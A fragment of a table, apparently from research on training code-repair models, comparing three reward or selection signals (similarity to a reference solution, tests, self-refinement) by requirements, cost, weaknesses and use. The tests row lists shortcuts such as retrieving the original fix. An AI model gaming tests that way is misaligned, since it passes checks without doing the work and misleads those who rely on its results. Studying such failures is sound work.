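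| Similarity to a finished version | An accepted solution for every training task | Very low, with no code to run | Improves form more than function* | Reinforcement learning; no use in selection, since new tasks have no accepted solution |
| Tests | A working environment and tests that cover the request | Running every attempt; 92.8 seconds per issue* | Ties, missing cases, and shortcuts such as retrieving the original fix | Reinforcement learning; selection among 50 patches* |
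| Self-refinement | A policy already trained against another reward* | Writing the extra patches; 16.6 seconds per issue* | Probably repeats that reward's mistakes, though nobody has measured this* | Four rounds of five patches* |
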